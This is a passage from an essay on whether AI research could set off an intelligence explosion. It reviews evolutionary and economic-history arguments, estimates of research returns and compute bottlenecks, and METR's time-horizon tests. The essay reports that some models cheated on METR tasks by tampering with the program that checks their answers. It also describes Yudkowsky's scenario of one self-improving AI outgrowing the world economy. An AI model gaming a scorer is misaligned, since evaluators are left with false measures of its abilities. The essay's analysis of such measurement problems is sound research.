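Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors' brains grew by roughly that factor over five million years. During that time, *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, evolved into *Homo erectus* and then into modern humans. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the fossils, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

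He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, the saved energy would do more good elsewhere in the body, and brains would shrink. Brains grew instead, so bigger brains must have kept producing useful thought, and that thought must have kept helping their owners survive and reproduce.

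Natural selection achieved this although it is slow and has no foresight. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading, and if it does, it takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. The pressure for better brains also came from outside the brain, whereas a self-improving AI would supply its own. He reasons that if steady pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grows with each gain should produce an explosion.

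The usual reply, close to Chollet's, is that culture explains most of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees can do. Once people could talk, and later write, each generation could build on what the last had learned, and there were soon far more people than chimpanzees. Perhaps a modest change in the brain was enough to make this possible, and the gain cannot be repeated.

Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, but answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, because they pass on skills slowly through speech and schooling, while an AI system could copy a skill whole. He adds that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing. But he concedes that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. The objection has become stronger since he wrote, because developers now train language models on much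 of what humanity has written. These models start with the benefits of culture, so they cannot get the same boost by acquiring it later.

Christiano made a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build up technology, because being slightly better at either would hardly have helped them. These abilities stayed close to zero until they began to matter, and then improved quickly. This explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees without assuming that every small improvement in a mind brings a huge increase in power. AI companies, by contrast, work on useful abilities all the time, so they should leave fewer large, easy gains untouched. Yudkowsky himself thinks selection pressure on brains probably rose over time. If so, some of the apparent acceleration came from more selection rather than better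 returns.

The fossils are therefore reasonable evidence against a barrier to increasing intelligence between apes and humans. They are much weaker evidence about progress beyond humans, which is where Good's argument begins. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong recent selection for size. Either greater intelligence no longer led to having more children, or larger brains no longer added much intelligence. Only the second explanation would count against an intelligence explosion.

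### More people, more ideas

Economic history has a feedback loop that more closely resembles the growth equations. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, so technology should improve faster. For most of history, better technology also let the land feed more people, so the population grew while incomes stayed near subsistence. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

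Kremer's figures roughly fit this prediction until the 1960s.

| Starting date | World population | Average growth a year in the period that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC (to AD 1) | 4 million | 0.037% |
| AD 1 (to 1600) | 170 million | 0.073% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania around 10,000 BC. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans renewed contact around 1500. The regions' ranking by technology did match their ranking by land area. Tasmania lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of mainland Australia, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. Four regions would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. The match is suggestive,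 but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

The early population figures are less reliable than they look. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, growth would have been about 0.042% a year before that date and 0.047% a year from then until 1600, so most of the acceleration would disappear. Kremer gets similar results from three other sets of estimates, but all of them depend on guesses about the distant past. One participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled this history himself, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to verbal argument.

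The loop also stopped. The model that had the population reaching infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 was a similar curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960. Instead, population growth slowed because richer people had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced many more inventors.

This break could count for or against an explosion. A feedback loop that had held for thousands of years failed when one link changed, long before growth reached any physical limit. But that link was human fertility, and a company with money can copy an AI researcher whatever the birth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that machines able to replace human labour might change the slowdown, but finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

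### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. Hanson fitted models of this kind to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, and the one he prefers has three periods, or modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became the largest part of the economy | Speed compared with the mode before |
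|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a very slow transition that was only half complete in 2020. If a new growth mode brought a similar increase in speed, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the first noticeable change, it would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause, but he bases the forecast only on the pattern of past growth modes.

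The range of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" looks precise only because it averages so few jumps. A simpler model in the same paper, the sum of four exponential curves, gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. Hanson also tested both models on data that ended in 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the one he preferred predicted 22-fold.

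The preferred model's formula implies that world output should have doubled between 2000 and about 2013. It took until 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has studied long-run growth. The growth modes still show that the growth rate of the past century need not last, but they cannot show that another jump is coming, let alone that AI will cause it.

### Research that keeps getting harder

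Economists have better data on how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.

Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year in chips and about 5% a year in seeds for crops such as corn and soybeans. For drugs, measured by the number of new ones that American regulators approve, it fell by about 3.5% a year, or by a factor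 of five between 1970 and 2015.

This is the best evidence that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad relies on it in his case against an explosion. But the feedback loop adds researchers, so the important quantity is r, the number of times a technology doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort.

Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5. For corn, r was about 0.2, since yields roughly doubled in the forty years to 2009 while research on corn seed grew about 23-fold on the narrowest measure, or four and a half doublings. Progress in chips would have sped up enormously if chips had supplied all the chip researchers in proportion to their density, but progress in corn would have slowed down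 if robots that ran on corn had done all the corn research.

So the technology with the fastest decline in research productivity also has returns furthest above the threshold. Transistor density overstates progress, since a chip with twice as many transistors is seldom twice as useful. Still, the figures for chips, crops and drugs are not enough by themselves to show whether a software loop would grow or fade. They count most strongly against Bostrom's assumption that the required effort stays the same.

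Part of the decline may also come from how people organise research. Yudkowsky thinks human science "scales extremely poorly with throwing more warm bodies at a field". He points out that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, and suggests that old scientists delay new ideas until they retire. If he is right, a workforce of AI copies might do better than the figures imply. But he offers this as a guess from outside his field, and spending data cannot show how much of the decline comes from bad organisation and how much from harder problems.

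### Chips that help design chips

Engineers have designed chips with the help of computers for decades, so chips were already a self-improving technology during the period that Bloom and his colleagues studied. Chips became millions of times denser, and design software improved with them. Yet companies needed that 18-fold increase in research effort to keep up the pace.

The loop was weak because the tools never replaced the engineers. Chip design therefore suggests that AI systems may speed up some research tasks without soon accelerating the whole process. It doesn't show what would happen if AI took over the remaining tasks too.

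In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs of a similar loop across the whole economy. He notes that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But people also need goods that computers cannot supply, such as food, and production also requires labour, energy and materials. In his model, growth takes off only if computers and other information capital can replace those inputs easily enough, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1. Computers then make up a growing share of the economy, and they can produce more computers.

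Even then, growth becomes extreme only after about 70 years in an example where the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10% a year. Wages rise too, because total income grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks.

Nordhaus then checked American data for six signs of such a take-off, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year.

| Sign | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: about 1 | |
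| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | More than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains from computers appear in other industries | No | |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The published version of his paper appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it cannot show what newer systems will do.

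The tests are good evidence about the past. One technology improved extremely fast for seventy years, and overall productivity growth still fell, which is what bottlenecks would produce. But the tests would give little warning of an intelligence explosion. The two dates come from extending slow trends at a steady pace, while the model predicts that change will speed up. An intelligence explosion could also begin in the software of a few companies long before it altered capital's share of national income. Nordhaus acknowledges that superintelligent machines could take over automating further tasks, which his data could not yet reflect.

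### One project, the whole economy or a steep slope?

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from this history in a long 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. They agreed that AI could bring far faster growth than today's, but disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everybody else.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to "bottleneck" until it is good enough to keep improving itself, then to break through. In the case he describes, a single AI improves itself for a period that could be years or seconds. It learns to predict protein structures, uses that knowledge to design molecular machines, and ends up more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

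Hanson expects many AI systems and companies to improve together, because each depends on tools and knowledge that others produce. He prefers to reason from well-measured cases. In his best-developed scenario, companies run simulated copies of human brains as workers. Yudkowsky objected that this model increases only the number of minds, and that no number of chimpanzees could replace one human scientist. Hanson replied that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible. That is a reasonable point about method, but if better minds matter much more than additional ones, his growth estimates will be too low.

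Economic growth and evolution differ in whether improvements spread to competitors. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others because knowledge crosses borders. China could grow at 8% a year while Australia grew at 3% because China was importing methods that others had already developed. Our ancestors did pull ahead of chimpanzees, which could not acquire their genes. A lead in AI could last if an AI's improvements stayed inside one project, as genes stay inside a species, but not if staff, publications and rival products spread them.

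In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse at it but already very valuable. He expects investors to pay for these weaker systems, which will transform the economy before the strongest arrive. His testable prediction is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a sudden jump, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, almost enough to meet Nordhaus's definition of a singularity.

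AI progress since then has counted most against Yudkowsky's account of how AI would develop before an intelligence explosion. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the structure of single proteins. It was a specialised program that could not improve itself, and no intelligence explosion followed. General systems then improved publicly over years, while helping with a growing share of the work on their successors. Yudkowsky had expected only a narrow range between systems that stall and systems that break through. He had also called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI from growth in computing power, but much of the later progress came from training models with far more of it. He allowed that somebody might start an explosion by spending an unprecedented amount on computing, and he wrote that a slowly self-improving mind would still be moving towards the breakthrough.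 The gradual progress so far therefore counts against his expectations but does not refute the idea of a sudden jump.

Hanson was right that improvements would spread from one project to others. Several companies in the United States and China have produced comparable language models, often within months of one another, and no project has moved far ahead of the rest. But this progress has come from a handful of companies with huge computing budgets, not the whole economy, and their models learned from text, while nobody has yet simulated a human brain.

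The public record fits Christiano best, since weaker systems came first and millions of people use them. His claim about the economy is more doubtful. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, although AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because AI may become very good at the narrow tasks of improving algorithms without becoming equally good at most other work. They roughly calculate that each one-point gain on an index of AI ability has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. That figure has been rising, but self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. If the figure passed 15% while the world economy still took about twenty years to double, Christiano would be right that progress inside AI companies was continuous, but probably wrong that the economy would change first.

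## Measured returns to AI research and the need for computing power

Published estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to about 4. The method that gave an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.2 for corn should also work for AI software, but nobody has a good record of either software quality or the research effort behind it.

### How researchers estimate r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimate r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measure software quality using existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen.

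They measure research effort by counting published papers. For language models, they count papers listed under both natural language processing and deep learning in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors, which would serve the same purpose.

If software quality triples in a year while the number of papers doubles, quality has doubled about 1.6 times for one doubling of effort, so r is about 1.6. The full calculation starts with a wide range of possible values for the parameters in the standard growth equation and gives most weight to those that fit the data. It produces a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true r if the equation and the data are right.

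The statistical approach comes from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who estimated r for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tadepalli compares their estimate with later ones, including the range in Eth and Davidson's paper for Forethought.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
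| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | | 1 to 4 |

At face value, the language-model estimates suggest an explosion, since the whole interval is above 1. The chess estimate is below 1, however, and progress in chess is the best documented, because program ratings show the improvement from year to year. The other areas have only an average growth rate for the whole period.

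With only an average rate, it is also hard to separate λ, the return to having more researchers at once, from β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Values of 1.4 and 0.74 fit steady growth as well as 0.7 and 0.37, because both pairs have the same ratio, r = 1.89. Ho and Whitfill call the fitted values of λ unrealistic because they exceed 1, but hope that the ratio is still about right. The example in which progress sped up tenfold in 17 months used these values of λ and β, so the data give much better support for its conclusion that progress would accelerate than for its timetable.

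Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled. That makes r about 0.96. Replacing a count of papers with one company's inputs halves the estimate for language models and moves it below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so they use an r of exactly 1.

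### Errors that raise or lower the estimates

Some likely errors make estimates of r too high. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so it is hard to separate the progress that came from research from the progress that came from extra chips. An estimate that credits software with the gains from both is too high for a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

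Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). As Tadepalli reports, they retrained older language model designs with and without particular inventions, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. Together, the inventions they studied made training 6,930 times as efficient. Changes that help more in larger runs contributed a factor of about 2,700, which leaves the 2.6-fold gain mentioned earlier. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of these scale-dependent changes, because it saves a lot of compute in a large run but relatively little in a small one.

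An old invention of this kind becomes more valuable whenever companies buy more chips, so measured efficiency can rise even in a year with no new inventions. That part of the growth would stop if compute stopped growing. But a company that bought no more chips could still do training runs as large as today's, and it would get the full benefit of a new invention that helps large runs. The 2.6-fold figure is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to a software-driven explosion, unless researchers need ever larger runs to find such inventions.

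Better training data might also account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If companies depend on human experts for this data, adding more AI researchers may not help much. But Ho and Whitfill point out that AI systems could also check and filter data, write more varied problems and build environments for models to practise in. So this finding could matter a lot or hardly at all.

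Other errors make r look too low. As Chan and colleagues note, most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools, both of which have made models much more useful. If the measured effort includes the researchers who produced those gains, the estimates include their work but not its results.

Poor measures of labour can make estimates of r too high or too low. For example, transformers commonly use residual connections, which let information skip some of a model's layers and were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers. Because r depends on growth, this omission distorts the estimate only if the number of vision researchers grew at a different rate from the number of language researchers.

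Ho and Whitfill suspect that their OpenAI-based estimate of r is too low because it leaves out academic research. OpenAI has used ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including academic research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. However, they note that many academic ideas may not work in the largest models, which is a reason to leave that research out. A company's headcount is also an imperfect measure of research effort because it includes people in sales and operations.

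### From 1.1-fold to tenfold a year

Estimates of how fast software improves vary even more than estimates of r. The table gives figures that Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues take from earlier research on language models. The last column converts each figure into the r it would imply if research effort grew 2.36-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's estimate of staff growth at leading AI companies.

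| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, only changes that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, the largest runs | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining, 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
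| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Training efficiency, recent estimate used by Chan and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. The lowest cover a single stage of training and exclude gains that depend on scale, while the highest include every way of getting more from the same compute. Individual estimates are also imprecise. For the 231 models, the 95% confidence interval for the time needed to halve the required compute is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

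Measured returns also depend on the period studied. Ho and Whitfill assume steady progress but think the evidence for it is weak, and they suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this because they have little reliable information about how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

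Prices are easier to observe but less informative. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this fall to software, but cheaper hardware also contributed.

The implied values of r are rough because the staff figure covers the years since late 2022, while some of the efficiency figures begin in 2012. They still show that the choice of progress measure can produce almost any answer. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, almost twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

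The row on running models is probably the most relevant to the size of an AI workforce. Its estimate comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and the 90% interval, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, is wide enough that r could be above or below 1.

### When labour grows and computing power does not

In the past, the number of AI researchers and their computing power grew together. In a software-driven explosion, the number of researchers would multiply while the compute for their experiments stayed about the same. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If AI companies need that much experimentation, extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for access to chips.

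Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this. A company that spends its research budget efficiently will divide it between people and compute according to how much each contributes. They guess that 59% to 75% of the budget goes to compute, and use two-thirds as their central figure. Labour then contributes one-third, so if labour alone grows, r falls to a third of its earlier value, which lowers the central estimate from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Only the language-model interval still extends above 1, with an upper end of 1.07.

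Eth and Davidson's range falls less once they account for compute, from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Labour's share, which both groups had to guess, therefore matters about as much as r itself.

Like Davidson and Houlden's equation, the simple correction assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. This depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and experimental compute. If a company minimises its costs, σ is the percentage by which it increases compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company could replace missing experiments with more careful design and better choices about what to test. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits how much research the company can do, however many researchers it hires.

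Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case requires after full automation. Their conditions look like this in terms of r and β:

| Elasticity (σ) | Condition for explosive growth with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so each discovery makes the next one easier |

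Only the last condition would let a fixed team of human researchers set off an intelligence explosion without AI, and Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

An elasticity below 1 still allows a large speed-up before compute becomes the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers a common form of the equation with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30 times. At that pace, two and a half years of progress would fit into a month, so an intelligence explosion could still occur before the bottleneck ended it. If labour and compute start with equal weight, research effort can at most double at an elasticity of 0.5, but it can increase about 500-fold at 0.9. A small error in the elasticity can therefore greatly change the forecast.

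### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of computing power fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes.

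The study used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, the study used the cost of renting the chips each company had probably been using. It had no direct figures for research compute, so it assumed this was always a third of the compute used to train models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

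In the first version of the model, researchers need computing power of any kind. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. The estimate is then −0.10, slightly below the theoretical minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

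The two versions give different results because the price of computing power and the price of a useful experiment moved in opposite directions. Suppose the cost of a calculation halves while the largest training runs become ten times as big. An experiment at a tenth of the largest scale then costs five times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour if the relevant price is that of a calculation, but that they couldn't do without it if the relevant price is that of a useful experiment.

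Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first relies on better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimated elasticity, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The weakest part of the study is its assumed ratio for research compute, which is one to three, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine to one for OpenAI. The calculation uses only changes over time, so a wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed a lot, both results could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong", since it in effect assumes that every company could always run the same number of large experiments.

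The data also provide little independent evidence, because the four companies all grew quickly at the same time. The study's two numbers are less useful than its finding that the size of the experiments researchers need matters most.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The most direct reply to the compute objection is that researchers rarely need to test an idea at full scale. They can train small models, plot how performance improves with size and extend the curve to a large one. Chan and colleagues note that this already works from very small scales. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one large run.

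In Whitfill and Wu's second model, learning from runs a thousand times smaller increases the number of useful experiments a thousandfold, but only once. After that, the number stays fixed while the AI workforce keeps growing, so the bottleneck returns. Small experiments can sustain an explosion only if AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating from them. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but nobody knows by how much.

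Gundlach and colleagues' results can support either side. If the most valuable inventions help mainly in large training runs, a researcher who tests them only on small models might see little benefit and discard them. Yet Gundlach and colleagues reached their conclusions by extrapolating from smaller experiments, which suggests that researchers can sometimes see how an invention's benefit grows with scale before they pay for a large run.

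The reply to Thorstad's bottlenecks, that better software also makes experiments need less compute, applies here too. Compute for experiments would then effectively grow in step with the number of AI researchers, so neither would limit the other. The elasticity would no longer matter, and the condition for an explosion would again be r above 1.

Whitfill and Wu answer that companies use the same gain to train better models. If useful experiments must grow along with the best models, each one takes as large a fraction of the company's compute as before, and the gain disappears. Both sides could be right about different kinds of research. A faster way to run an existing model can be tested on that model, while a new training method may show its value only in a model close to the next one.

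AI researchers could also look for improvements that need few or no experiments, some of which might come from mathematical reasoning or more efficient code for existing chips. However, a chip's capacity limits how much better code can help. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the basic routines that run on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, perfect code could only double their speed.

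Even with enough chips, a huge workforce would have to wait for some experiments to finish before planning the next ones. Ho and Whitfill mention a model by Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve at once. The model avoids the absurd prediction that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

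### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the same historical records will add little, and they propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give some researchers larger compute budgets than others and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many, compute would look like a much weaker bottleneck. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or train models on old and new data with the same algorithm to see how much of the progress came from the data.

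Few organisations could afford the most informative of these experiments, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale requires a training run of that size. The companies that could afford them would have to take compute away from their own products and research. A randomised trial would also last only months, so it might miss ideas that take years to produce results.

One reader in the online discussion of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. They would rather study the tasks that AI systems must take over and what still stops them from doing so, such as their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty in learning continuously. This would be a good way to find out when AI could automate research, but not whether progress accelerates afterwards, which r and the elasticity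 are used to estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper methods. A company could vary the amount of AI labour it gives to different teams, which is easier than moving people between them. The cheapest option is to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Managers make this kind of judgement whenever they divide a budget, and their answers would be better evidence than a ratio taken from one company in one year. They might still guess badly, especially about a workforce a thousand times larger than any they have led.

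## Tests of how well AI systems do AI research

Researchers can test whether AI systems can do AI research more easily than they can measure r, because they can give a system a piece of that research and compare its work with a person's. AI systems do best in these tests when a computer can score the result, and much worse when a person has to judge it.

### The time horizon and its limits

METR, whose time horizons Tadepalli used, published new results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on METR's tests of public models and warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially,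 but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff should be good judges of the results. But their verdict of "not useful" doesn't show how far the designs fell short. It covers both an evaluation that needs another day's work and one that is worthless, and an AI system that produced the first kind would be much closer to doing the job.

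METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is calculated from the older, automatically scored tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The average time of those who succeed is the task's length. METR then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

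The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an AI system spends on them. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system's success rate on individual tasks at its horizon can also be far from half. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between one and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

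*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. METR also fitted a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, to the data up to March 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better, so those data showed no sign of singular growth. But if the doubling time has since shortened, a single exponential no longer fits all the data.

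Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. Fixing the curve's position requires tasks on both sides of the 50% point, and METR had few tasks that were too long for the best models to complete. Tadepalli found only 15 tasks in the set that took people more than four hours.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, and METR estimates the model's time horizon from 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours.

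| Tasks solved out of 20 | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours |
| 15 | 48 hours |
| 18 | 144 hours |
| 19 | 304 hours |
| 20 | No upper limit |

Near the top of the range, one more success doubles the estimate, so a faulty task or a lucky run could double it too. The longer tasks that METR added in November should reduce this problem, although their lengths are estimates.

Cheating makes the problem worse. A model cheats when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answer. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. On the simplified curve, an 11-hour horizon means a success rate of about 41% on 16-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon means about 94%. The large gap in hours comes from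 a dispute over whether roughly half the runs count as successes.

If runs in which the model cheated count as failures, the score probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had needed to. If they count as successes, the score partly measures how well the model can fool the scorer. The lower score is still the better guide to research ability, because a result obtained by cheating is no use to anyone who wants to build on it.

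For time horizons below 16 hours, the growth rate is more reliable than the individual estimates. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and errors in the human times as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

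He could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. If so, the true horizon has grown faster than METR reported. METR itself points to an error in the other direction, since the people it hires know little about a project beforehand and probably take longer than someone who works on it every day.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems, so a fairly small improvement could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. Part of the early growth in time horizons may therefore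 have required little improvement. This can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above half an hour.

### Faster code and better models

Other tests give an AI system a research problem and score how far it gets. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic has estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

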